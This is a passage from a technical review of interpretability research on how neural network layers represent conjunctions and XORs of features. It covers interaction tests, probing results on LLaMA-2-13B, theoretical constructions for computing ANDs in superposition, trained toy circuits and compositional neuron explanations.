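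The paper also proves that the AND of two weakly represented features may remain inseparable even after another MLP layer of any width. The proof uses the same square, which contains positive and negative examples that are arbitrarily close together. The output of a layer with fixed weights can change only at a limited rate as its input changes, so any readout must give nearly the same value on both sides of the border.

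This argument shows that no layer can recover the AND to within any error smaller than one half. It doesn't show that the AND is inseparable, since separability requires no minimum gap, and in this example one layer is in fact enough to separate it. Call the coordinates $z_1$ and $z_2$. Three neurons can compute the smaller of the two,

$$\text{ReLU}(z_1) - \text{ReLU}(-z_1) - \text{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2) = \min(z_1, z_2),$$

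which is positive exactly when both coordinates are. The practical point survives in a weaker form: when examples lie arbitrarily close to an attribute's boundary, a further layer can't turn the attributes into a clean signal for their conjunction.

Features with a small reading error don't have this problem. By a companion theorem, two neurons that each read one such feature represent the AND to within some error $\varepsilon'$. These neurons may form an additive code, in which case the bound above implies that $\varepsilon'$ is at least 1/4. According to the paper, a wider layer can make the error for the AND as small as the error for the attributes.

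### The interaction test

The quantity that was zero for every additive readout is the interaction described earlier for living and dead men and women. For any response $r$ measured in the four cases, it is

$$I = r_{11} - r_{10} - r_{01} + r_{00}.$$

The response can be one neuron's average activation, a probe's output, or a whole activation vector, in which case $I$ is a vector too.

| Response | $r_{00}$ | $r_{10}$ | $r_{01}$ | $r_{11}$ | $I$ |
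|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Female" neuron | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of "female" and "living" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 0.5)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The neuron in the last row is neither an attribute neuron nor a dedicated one. It responds somewhat to each attribute alone and more than twice as strongly to both together. A neuron with a cut-off can easily behave this way, so a nonzero interaction does not by itself show that a neuron is dedicated. Researchers need to look at all four values to tell whether it is.

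The interaction also depends on where researchers measure it. Before the ReLU, the same neuron has the values −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and its interaction is zero. The interaction arises only when the ReLU replaces −0.5 with zero.

With three attributes, there are three interactions between pairs and one among all three. The three-way interaction is the sum of the response to all three attributes and the responses to each one alone, minus the responses to each pair and the response to none. It equals 1 for a neuron that computes the AND of all three. A neuron that responds to living women regardless of soccer has an interaction between gender and life status but a three-way interaction of zero. The test could therefore identify a code between three single-attribute neurons and one neuron for the whole combination.

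### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists use the same test on recordings from animals. They say a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several aspects of a task. The selectivity is linear if the neuron's response to a combination is the sum of its responses to the parts, and nonlinear if the parts interact. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* gives the grandmother cell as a familiar case of the nonlinear kind, with the example of a cell that responds to the conjunction of "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired" but to none of these properties individually.

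In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings of 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other. After a delay, it had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it with eye movements. Four choices for the first object, three for the second and two tasks make 24 conditions.

The researchers estimated the dimensionality of the responses, which is the number of independent axes needed to specify the average activity in every condition, by counting how many ways of sorting the 24 conditions into two classes a linear classifier could learn. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task produced fewer than 8 dimensions. The recorded activity reached the maximum of 24 dimensions as the researchers enlarged the population with resampled neurons. With 24 dimensions,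 a linear readout could sort the conditions into any two classes, including classes that depend on XOR.

Grandmother cells, each responding to a single condition, could also have produced 24 dimensions, but the activity was too dense for that, with many neurons responding in many conditions. So a population can have strong interactions without dedicated neurons. The same could be true of a language model's neurons for gender and life status.

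The interactions were also correlated with the monkeys' performance. In the task that required eye movements, the responses had lower dimensionality when the monkeys made mistakes, although a decoder could still identify both objects. The drop remained after the researchers removed the linear part of the responses, but not after they removed the nonlinear part. A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show this correlation.

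A later study, *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, found only limited nonlinear selectivity in either area. How much the attributes interact probably depends on the brain area and the task, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same in every layer of a language model either.

### XORs of unrelated features in LLaMA-2-13B

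A linear probe can't read an XOR from an additive code, so an XOR probe is a much better test for an interaction than an AND probe. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that neural networks might commonly compute XORs of features. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought this very implausible and set out to refute it in 2024 by running XOR probes on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, but concluded that Shah was right.

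Marks used about 1,500 statements that a city is in a country and about 1,500 that a city is not. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", so each statement had three yes-or-no features: whether it began with Alice's name, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest, using the residual stream at layer 14, at the final full stop.

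The probes read the XORs of these features with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on the test statements. Test accuracy matters more than training accuracy here because a linear probe with more weights than training examples can fit almost any labels it is trained on. These probes had a weight for each of the residual stream's 5,120 entries but only about 2,400 training statements.

The most surprising case was the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not", which has no obvious use in predicting text. Marks then removed the average difference between negated and unnegated statements, so that no linear probe could detect "not" well, but probes could still detect the XOR of "not" with the other features. Similar results appeared when the name came at the end, and when random text ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

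Accuracy on an XOR has to be compared with 75%, not 50%. A probe that computes OR agrees with XOR in three of the four cases and is wrong only when both features hold. An additive code can't do better than this when the four groups are equal in size. To see why, write the probe's score as

$$r = c + ux + vy + n,$$

where $n$ stands for everything else that affects the score and varies in the same way in all four groups. For any fixed value of $n$, the scores satisfy $r_{11} + r_{00} = r_{10} + r_{01}$. A correct XOR probe would need both scores on one side of this equation to be above the threshold and both on the other side to be below it, which is impossible. At least one of the four cases is therefore wrong for every value of $n$, and accuracy can't exceed 75%. Near-perfect accuracy shows either an interaction or other variation that itself depends on the two features.

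As a control, Marks shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the spread of its weights. Probes could still detect the name and the word "not", but their accuracy on the XOR no longer exceeded 75%. Some other probes on the shuffled model scored below 50%. One likely cause was the small set of statements, since a chance pattern in the training part tends to be reversed in the test part. To check for this problem, Marks repeated the banana-and-shed experiment with 10,000 inputs.

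A commenter who tried a similar experiment on another company's internal model got a weaker result. Probes detected the name "Alice" and the sentiment of an Amazon review with over 90% accuracy, but reached at most 75% on their XOR. If a probe classified the name perfectly and the sentiment with 90% accuracy, the OR rule would score 70%, so 75% is consistent with a small interaction at most. Another commenter found that in the smallest Pythia model, XOR accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one point in training. The near-perfect results for LLaMA-2-13B may therefore depend on the model or on the very regular statements.

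### Where the readable XORs come from

A readable XOR follows directly if the layer has a direction for the conjunction, since

$$x \text{ XOR } y = x + y - 2\,(x \text{ AND } y).$$

Marks gives the example of the first name "Michael" and the last name "Jordan", whose AND is useful for a model to compute because it identifies a famous person. A probe could then read their XOR by combining the AND with the two attributes. Similarly, a dedicated neuron for living women would make the XOR of "female" and "living" readable. But this doesn't explain the cases where the AND has no apparent meaning.

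For those cases, Marks favored the explanation that the model computes many useful features, each slightly correlated with the conjunction beyond its correlation with the separate attributes. A probe could combine these weak signals. The shuffled control fits this explanation, since a shuffled model computes nothing useful. The near-perfect accuracy fits it less well, because it would require either many such features or a few very reliable ones.

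One commenter proposed that the model computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present. For example, two features may rely on the same attention head, which then has to divide its limited attention between them. Or they may drive the same MLP neuron, which responds less to one when the other has already activated it. A probe can use even a small difference if it is consistent. On this account, the interaction is a side effect of shared components, and the model hasn't computed an XOR for any purpose.

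Some XORs are clearly useful, however. Whether a statement is true depends on the XOR of whether it contains "not" and whether it would be true without the "not". Gurnee and colleagues describe another case, from a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for the colours of the pieces failed, and researchers first found the colours only with nonlinear probes. Later work found a linear representation of whether each piece belonged to the player about to move. That property is the opposite of an XOR, because it holds when the piece and the player are both black or both white. The model's feature therefore combined two attributes that people would naturally treat as separate.

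XORs may also arise almost automatically. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough MLP layer with random weights makes the ANDs of all pairs of features readable with a small error, if only a few features are present at once. They suggest that this could explain Marks's results. The shuffled control doesn't fit this explanation well, because shuffling left the separate features readable but not their XOR. But the theorem assumes a sufficiently wide layer with clean inputs, and a shuffled language model may not meet those conditions. In another commenter's small test with ten random layers, XOR became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature, as is often the case in trained transformers.

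### Readable does not mean used

These explanations differ in whether the XOR is useful to the model, but a probe would give the same result under all of them. A probe's direction is fitted to the labels, and the next layer need not read that direction. Hänni and colleagues draw this conclusion from their random layers, whose ANDs are readable even though no later layer has been trained to read them. They add that even a direction that explains 80% of the variance may not be strong evidence that the model uses the concept.

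Marks looked at the principal components of the activations, the directions along which they vary most. "Contains not" appeared along the first component and "begins with Alice" along the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. The XOR was therefore present but weaker than the separate features.

The performance of probes on new kinds of text supports the same conclusion. Suppose a layer has equally strong, perpendicular directions for "female", for "living" and for their XOR, and a researcher trains a "female" probe only on living people. The XOR direction separates living women from living men as well as the "female" direction does, so the probe weights both equally. For dead people, the relation between XOR and gender is reversed, so the two signals cancel and the probe's accuracy falls to 50%.

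Probes usually transfer better than this. Marks's probe for true statements worked well on statements that began with "Bob:" after training only on those that began with "Alice:", though it transferred less well from unnegated to negated statements. So training a "female" probe on living people and testing it on dead people would be a quick first check for a strong interaction. A drop in accuracy could also come from differences in period or context, so the two groups would need the same matching as before.

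### Tests of additivity in 2026

Much current work still assumes that concepts combine by addition. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) builds this assumption into its definition of superposition, in which the activation vector is the sum of one term for each concept and one term for everything else. Each term may trace a curve or surface instead of a single direction. Using a probe based on this definition, Modell found a curve for time in Llama 2-7b from the release years of 29,503 songs, films and books. Adding vectors that followed the curve changed the years in the model's answers. This shows that assuming addition can be useful, but Modell fitted the sum without testing for interactions between time and other concepts.

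Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, test for them directly. They study words that can belong to more than one grammatical class, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They average a model's hidden states for each word $i$ in each class $c$ and split the average into four parts:

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha$ is the part a word contributes in every class, and $\beta$ is the part a class contributes to every word. The remainder, $\gamma$, is specific to the combination, such as "walk" as a verb. With two words and two classes, $\gamma$ is $\pm I/4$, where $I$ is the interaction and the sign depends on the cell.

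The squared length of a noisy vector is positive even if the true vector is zero, so a finite sample would always seem to contain an interaction. To avoid this, the researchers split the observations in half, estimate $\gamma$ separately in each half, and take the dot product of the two estimates. Random errors in the two halves are unrelated and tend to cancel, while a real interaction appears in both.

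Houghton and colleagues consistently found an interaction between word and class in six pretrained transformers and two kinds of linguistic category. The interaction grew across the layers and overlapped with the directions for words and classes, so it didn't occupy a separate part of the space. A code for "walk as a verb" is therefore partly additive and partly specific to the combination.

Their toy experiments show that such an interaction may mean little. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on artificial languages in which they controlled the strength of every effect. When a language contained no interaction, networks with ReLU neurons still had a detectable one in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from false alarms. It was small, with a median of about 0.6% of the measured representation at the largest width. Networks without a nonlinearity can't produce an interaction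 from additive inputs, so the ReLU neurons must have created it even though the task didn't require it.

Interactions also appear in what models output. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests whether a model's success at recalling a fact, measured as the log-probability of the correct answer's first token, is the sum of how well it knows the fact and how easy the task is. The additive account failed at every training stage examined. The interaction between fact and task accounted for about 4% of the variance early in the first stage of pretraining, 10% by the end of that stage, and 21 to 23% in models after post-training. When success was measured as probability instead of log-probability, the interaction accounted for 41% in the final model, so its apparent size depends heavily on the scale. Because the study measured outputs, the result doesn't locate the interaction in any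 layer.

None of these studies measures the interaction between two personal attributes in MLP neurons. The split-half method could do this with little change, using the matched groups of people described earlier. Because small interactions can arise without serving a purpose, a study should also measure pairs that would not be useful for a model to combine, such as gender and whether a surname has an even number of letters. A neuron that encodes "living woman" should show a much larger interaction than those pairs do, and it should respond little to either attribute alone.

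## How one layer can compute an AND: constructions and trained toy networks

The simplest way for a layer to compute a conjunction is with the neuron described earlier for "social security", which has an input weight of 1 on each attribute and a bias of −1:

$$\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$$

| $x$ | $y$ | $x + y - 1$ | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

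The bias has to cancel all but one of the attributes, so a neuron that combines three attributes (living, female and soccer player) would need a bias of −2.

Giving every pair of $m$ attributes its own neuron takes $m(m-1)/2$ neurons, or 4,950 for 100 attributes. A thousand attributes need 499,500, almost as many as all 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B contain, and giving each triple its own neuron would take another 166 million.

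### Sharing neurons among all pairs

Hänni and colleagues asked how few neurons could do the same job. In their universal-AND task, a layer receives $m$ yes-or-no attributes, of which at most $s$ are present at once. For every pair of attributes, some weighted sum of the layer's neuron outputs must equal their AND to within a small error $\varepsilon$.

Their construction gives each neuron an input weight of 1 on a random subset of the attributes, a weight of 0 on the rest, and a bias of −1. The neuron fires when at least two attributes in its subset are present, and each further one adds 1 to its activation. To tell whether both attributes in a particular pair are present, we average the activations of all the neurons whose subsets include both.

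Take 1,000 attributes with three present at a time, and 10,000 neurons that each cover any given attribute with a probability of 5%. A neuron then covers about 50 attributes, which form 1,225 pairs. About 25 neurons cover both members of any given pair, and their average activation is on average:

| Attributes present | Average reading | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of the pair and one other | 1.05 | 1 |
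| One member and two others | 0.10 | 0 |
| Three others | 0.007 | 0 |

The readings are slightly too high because some of the 25 neurons also cover the other attributes present. A threshold of one half still separates the cases almost perfectly, and the layer uses a fiftieth as many neurons as it would with one neuron per pair. But the method depends on few attributes being present. With 20 present, the reading would be about 0.95 when only one member of the pair is present and 1.9 when both are, so the same threshold would misclassify most cases with only one member as having both.

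The theorem guarantees an error below $\varepsilon$ for every pair and every allowed input, which requires many more neurons than achieving a low average error. For a layer of $d$ neurons, Hänni and colleagues set the probability of covering an attribute to $\log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$, which requires on the order of $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ neurons. This number grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but it starts very high. In a survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that $\log_2^8 m$ is about 25 billion for a million attributes. With $\varepsilon = 1/4$ and the hidden constants set to 1, the layer would need 400 billion neurons, compared with 500 billion for one neuron per pair. The guarantee is therefore of little use for estimating what a layer of realistic size can do.

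These figures are for inputs in which each attribute is a clean, separate number. If the input is in superposition, a layer can only estimate each attribute from overlapping directions. Hänni and colleagues build that estimate into the neurons' input weights without changing the rest of the construction. The required width rises to about $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. (The abstract gives $m^{2/3}$, but the rest of the paper derives that rate for networks of many layers.) They also extend the construction to ANDs of three or more attributes by lowering the bias and letting each neuron cover more attributes.

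### Why random weights already work

In Hänni and colleagues' theorem about random layers, each input weight is drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero rather than designed, and the neurons have no bias. The readout for a pair of attributes adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two attributes have the same sign and subtracts the activations of neurons whose weights have opposite signs.

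When only $x$ is present, the sign of a neuron's weight for $y$ determines whether the readout adds or subtracts that neuron's activation but doesn't affect the activation itself, so the two groups cancel on average. When both attributes are present, weights of the same sign reinforce each other. Half of the same-sign neurons receive a large positive sum, and the other half receive a large negative sum that the ReLU sets to zero. With standard normal weights and no other attributes present, the average activation is 0.80 in the same-sign group and 0.33 in the opposite-sign group. Scaling this difference of 0.47 to 1 gives the AND.

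The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, because the readout averages over the whole layer. All the pairs are readable even though no neuron in such a layer has a special connection to any of them. If "female" and "living" are readable in the layer's input, a model could therefore have a readable "living woman" direction before it has learned anything about people.

### How many chosen conjunctions fit

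Only a minority of attribute pairs are useful to a language model, and it has to pass those on to later layers. Adler and Shavit (2024) study this setting in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Their network takes inputs in superposition, computes a given list of $m'$ conjunctions, and outputs the results in superposition so that another layer can compute with them.

The lower bound comes from counting bits. If a network design can be set to compute any such list of $m'$ pairs, its weights must hold enough information to specify the list, which takes on the order of $m'\log m'$ bits. A layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ neurons has $n^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, $n$ must be at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$. Equivalently, $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ conjunctions.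 For 1,000 neurons, ignoring constants, that is about 100,000. Storing the same number of sparse features without computing anything from them takes exponentially fewer neurons.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the bound, with on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons and no errors. They assume that at most two attributes are present at once. Allowing $v$ attributes multiplies the number of neurons by about $v2^v\log m$. A token that names a person could easily have ten known facts attached to it, and for ten attributes $v2^v$ alone is 10,240.

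The lower bound is consistent with the universal-AND result because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the two concern different tasks. The bound applies to a design that must be able to compute any list of conjunctions in any order, and it doesn't limit a network built for one particular function. Hänni and colleagues compute all pairs of $m$ attributes, which is always the same list, so the weights don't have to record it. Their construction needs only about $\sqrt{m}$ neurons for these roughly $m^2/2$ conjunctions, whereas the bound, if it applied, would require more than order $m$.

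The two constructions also share neurons differently. Hänni and colleagues give each attribute a random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an input channel, and compute the AND of two attributes in the neurons their sets share. For attributes that appear in few conjunctions, Adler and Shavit instead use output channels, where each conjunction gets its own random set of neurons and both attributes feed into it. "Female" would suit an input channel because it can combine with almost any other fact about a person, while a rare occupation would suit output channels.

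Output channels also appear in trained networks. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) examined only the signs of the learned weights and found that the inputs to a conjunction share a code spread across several neurons. The conference version, *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, adds that these codes overlap, so the neurons are polysemantic and the codes interfere with one another.

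Errors in such layers may come in bursts. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed a single layer of on-off units that computes conjunctions from randomly superposed attributes. They found that bringing the expected number of errors close to zero can take more dimensions than getting every output right with high probability, because the outputs depend on shared information from the input and, in rare cases, many are wrong at once.

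### A network trained on every pair

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on the universal-AND task with 100 attributes, 1,000 ReLU neurons and exactly three attributes present at a time. A trained readout layer then had to output the AND of every pair of attributes. Since most pairs have neither member present, Newgas weighted the errors so that the cases with no member, one member and both members present counted equally. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

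The networks learned a dense circuit, in which every neuron contributes to every output. Each neuron's input weights took only two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the attributes and −0.25 for the rest. Which attributes got which value seemed random. Newgas saw the same kind of circuit in layers of very different sizes, including layers with enough neurons to give each of the 4,950 pairs its own neuron.

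For any pair of attributes $x$ and $y$, the neurons fall into four classes according to their two weights. Let $p = 0.75$ be the probability of the positive weight, and let the bias be 0.05. Ignoring all other attributes, the activations are:

| Class | Weights for $x$ and $y$ | Share of neurons | Neither | Only $x$ | Only $y$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and 0.1 | $p^2$ = 56.25% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
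| B1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | $p(1-p)$ = 18.75% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25 and 0.1 | $p(1-p)$ = 18.75% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 and −0.25 | $(1-p)^2$ = 6.25% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The paper lists the share of class C as $p(1-p)$. This must be a misprint, because with that value the four shares add up to 112.5%, and the paper's error formula uses $(1-p)^2$ instead.

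The last row is exactly the AND. For the "both" column, the calculation is 4 × (0.25 + 0 − 0 − 0) = 1. With only $x$ present, it is 4 × (0.15 + 0 − 0.15 − 0) = 0. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, each letter stands for the average over a class, so the readout spreads a total weight of 4 over about 562 neurons in class A but about 62 in class C. Each class C neuron therefore gets about nine times the weight of a class A neuron. Newgas's plots of the trained readout also show larger weights in class C.

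Class A neurons respond most strongly when both attributes are present, but their activations are purely additive, with an interaction of 0.25 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0. Most of the nonlinearity comes from B1 and B2, which respond to one attribute but stop responding when the other is also present. If this circuit encoded living women, a researcher who examined only the neurons most active for living women would miss the neurons that contribute most to computing the AND.

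A different weighting of the same classes, (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C), gives XOR. Reading XOR takes larger weights than reading a single attribute, so a probe with a penalty on large weights would tend to find the attribute rather than the XOR. Newgas suggests this as one reason probes can still transfer to new data when XORs are readable, as most of Marks's probes did.

### Why training leads to a dense circuit

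Other attributes add noise to every neuron, and averaging over more neurons reduces that noise. In the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues, only the neurons that cover both attributes in a pair contribute to the pair's readout. In the dense circuit, every neuron contributes, although each one is noisier. Newgas estimates that the variance of a readout is on the order of $s/(\sqrt{d}\log^2 m)$ for the sparse construction and $s^2/d$ for the dense circuit. By this estimate, the dense circuit is more accurate when $s$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d}/\log^2 m$.

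This comparison applies to very large layers and can't explain the result for 1,000 neurons. With 100 attributes and natural logarithms, the formula $\log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$ gives each neuron a 67% probability of covering a given attribute, so the "sparse" construction would be dense too. The probability would drop to 5% only in a layer of about 180,000 neurons.

Weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, is probably a better explanation at this size. Replacing one weight of 1 with ten weights of 0.1 keeps their sum the same but reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.1. This favours spreading each computation over many neurons, even when the layer has enough neurons to give each pair its own and that solution would make no errors.

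Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The readout weights followed a similar pattern, and learning the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. So the trained circuit is close to the theorem's random layer, whose readout also adds the same-sign neurons (A and C) and subtracts the opposite-sign ones (B1 and B2).

Training doesn't always spread a computation so widely. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to take 100 features and output each feature's value if positive and zero otherwise. When trained with the usual squared error, the network computed half the outputs perfectly and ignored the other features. When trained with the fourth power of the error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, it computed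 all 100 about equally well. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the other feature in every case they tested.

An earlier version of this experiment seemed to show the same kind of sharing under squared error. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its apparent advantage to a side path that mixed the inputs. The function in these experiments is simpler than an AND, since each output depends on one feature. But the results show that it is hard to predict from the number of neurons alone whether a layer will use one neuron, six or all of them for a given computation.

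### What a k-sparse probe would find

The circuits would give quite different probing curves. The table assumes that three attributes are always present and that, as in the word-pair experiment, every negative is a near miss with exactly one member of the pair. It gives the share of near misses that a probe would wrongly accept if it accepts every target. The figures come from the idealised weights above, with the best choice of neurons.

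| How the layer encodes the pair | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dedicated neuron | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two attribute neurons | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random subsets, 5% of attributes per neuron | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| Newgas's dense circuit | 72% | 44% | 19% | 4% |

With random subsets, about 25 neurons take part in each pair, but any two of them are nearly enough to identify it, much like the group of neurons for "social security". A probe with small k can therefore detect a code that involves many neurons.

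In the dense circuit, no single neuron is much use to the probe, and its errors fall slowly as it adds neurons. The most useful neurons belong to B1 and B2, which are silent for every target, so the probe has to treat silence as evidence of a target. Ten such neurons give an AUC of about 0.99. A selection method that keeps only neurons with higher activations on the targets would pick from class A instead, and would need nearly 70 neurons to match that AUC.

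More attributes present at once would flatten the curves further. With 20 present, a probe on the random-subset code would need about 11 neurons for an AUC of 0.99, up from two. Hänni and colleagues expect networks that use superposition heavily to have few features localised to one neuron or a handful, and they contrast this with the small groups of neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found.

If a probe for living women did badly when limited to three neurons (k = 3), the layer might still have computed the conjunction and spread it over dozens or hundreds of neurons. An unrestricted probe would then detect it. A regression that beat the two-thirds limit would rule out an additive code, but a random layer could also beat that limit.

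### Differences from a language model

Newgas's network receives every attribute as a clean 0 or 1. A language model has to infer an attribute such as whether someone is alive from context, and the result reaches an MLP layer mixed with many other features. Errors in these inputs add to the noise that the readout has to average out.

The task also treats all 4,950 pairs as equally important, so dedicating a neuron to one pair is no more useful than dedicating it to another. In real text, some combinations are far more useful than others.

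The readout is also almost unconstrained. It has about 10 million trained weights, with a separate set for every ordered pair, and its only function is to extract the answers. In a language model, the MLP's second matrix has to compress the neurons' activations back into the residual stream, where each conjunction shares limited space with everything else stored there. Newgas describes the readout as a stand-in for later layers that use a large fraction of the possible conjunctions, which is a strong assumption for facts about people.

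Perhaps the most important difference is how often the attributes are present. Three in a hundred attributes are present in the toy task, whereas "female" and "living" may each hold for half the people in a text. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may partly use compositional codes whose attributes are often present, and their theory doesn't cover such codes.

Newgas's experiments with more attributes present suggest what might happen then. Once about ten of a hundred attributes were present, networks began to learn other solutions instead of the circuit, especially when they had no more neurons than attributes. In some, the first layer failed to train and the network relied on the readout. Others learned a purely additive rule, roughly $0.4(x + y)$, instead of computing the AND. This rule gives 0.4 for one attribute and 0.8 for both. For a rule $a(x + y)$ with no constant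 term, $a = 0.4$ minimises the squared error $a^2 + (2a - 1)^2$ when the three cases (neither, one or both attributes present) count equally.

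## Searches that start from the neurons instead of a chosen concept

Sparse probing starts from a label such as "living woman" and finds neurons that predict it. Some researchers instead start from one neuron, or a group of neurons that often fire together, and look for the description that best fits its activity. A probe can create a conjunction by adding up neurons that each respond to one attribute, whereas a description only summarizes activity that is already there. So if "female and living" fits a single neuron much better than either attribute does, that neuron probably responds to the combination.

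### A formula for each neuron

The search for combined descriptions began with *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020). An earlier method, Network Dissection, gave each neuron the single label that matched it best. Mu and Andreas also allowed logical formulas that join several labels with AND, OR and NOT.

They first turned each neuron's activations into yes-or-no values. In images, a neuron counted as on wherever its activation was in its own top 0.5%. They then scored each formula by its intersection over union (IoU), which compares the set $N$ of places where the neuron is on with the set $L$ of places where the formula is true:

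$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|N \cap L|}{|N \cup L|}$$

Suppose a dataset has 100 living women, 100 dead women, 100 living men and 100 dead men, and a neuron fires for exactly the living women. The label "female" has an IoU of 100/200 = 0.50, "female OR living" has 100/300 = 0.33, and "female AND living" has 100/100 = 1.00.

There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It keeps the ten best single labels, combines each with every other label, keeps the ten best results and repeats.

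They applied the search to the last 512 convolutional units of ResNet-18, an image network that recognises scenes, using 1,105 labels for scenes, objects, parts and colours. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. The match clearly improved but was still loose, since an IoU of 0.099 corresponds to an F1 of only 0.18. One unit that seemed to detect bullrings turned out to detect sports fields in general.

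Mu and Andreas then sorted 128 random units by hand. About 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the other 88, 50 had formulas with related labels, such as different kinds of tower. Another 28 each responded to a visual pattern that had no label of its own. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit that detects vertical rails. The last ten had formulas with exceptions, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". That unit contributes to the prediction "swimming hole", and making the water in a picture blue changed the prediction to "grotto" in many networks.

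### Few true conjunctions

None of these categories covers units that require two labels at once. The appendix lists formulas of up to three labels for units 0 to 39. By a rough count, 36 are pure unions and three are unions with an exception. Only one, "(dining room AND table) OR fire escape", joins two positive labels with AND.

Eight more units with a positive AND appear in a separate list of formulas shared by several units. Two of them have the formula "street AND sky AND white", which combines a scene, an object and a colour. This is the study's closest parallel to "living female soccer player", and it suggests that units for three-way combinations exist but are rare in this network.

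The second network classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its 1,024 units are MLP neurons, but they sit on top of an older recurrent network, not in a transformer. The labels were common words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the sentences. One neuron fired mainly when the first sentence contained "man" and the second didn't.

Exceptions are much more common here than in the image network. Of 21 formulas in the appendix, four join two positive properties with AND, such as a preposition in the second sentence and an overlap of more than 75%. Another 15 contain exceptions but no such pairing, and two are pure unions. The difference between the networks may come partly from the threshold. These neurons counted as on whenever their activation was above zero, which happened for many sentence pairs, so a formula can start from something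 very common, such as a noun in the first sentence, and then remove cases.

### How the search itself favours unions

The image labels also made the search unlikely to choose AND. A pixel usually belongs to one object, so "table AND car" selects almost nothing. As La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) explain in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, OR keeps every place that has either label, while AND discards every place that has only one of them. Labels for people would be a fairer test of AND, because everyone has a gender, a life status and an occupation.

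The beam can also drop the parts of a conjunction before the search has combined them. Take a neuron for living female soccer players, in a dataset with equal numbers of people in each of the eight combinations of these attributes. The labels "female", "living" and "soccer player" each have an IoU of only 0.25. If ten narrower labels, such as particular clubs and national teams, each scored higher, all three attributes would drop out of the beam. The search would then probably build a union of teams.

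La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that always finds the best formula of a permitted form, in about the same time as beam search, the usual method. When labels overlapped, 10 to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best. Conjunctions depend on overlapping labels, so earlier counts of them may be unreliable. The new algorithm has so far been applied only to convolutional image networks. It still builds formulas by adding one label at a time, which rules out XOR. If the last step is AND, the formula is false whenever the last condition fails, and if it is OR, the formula is true whenever that condition holds. XOR can be true when the last condition fails and false when it holds, so neither step can produce it.

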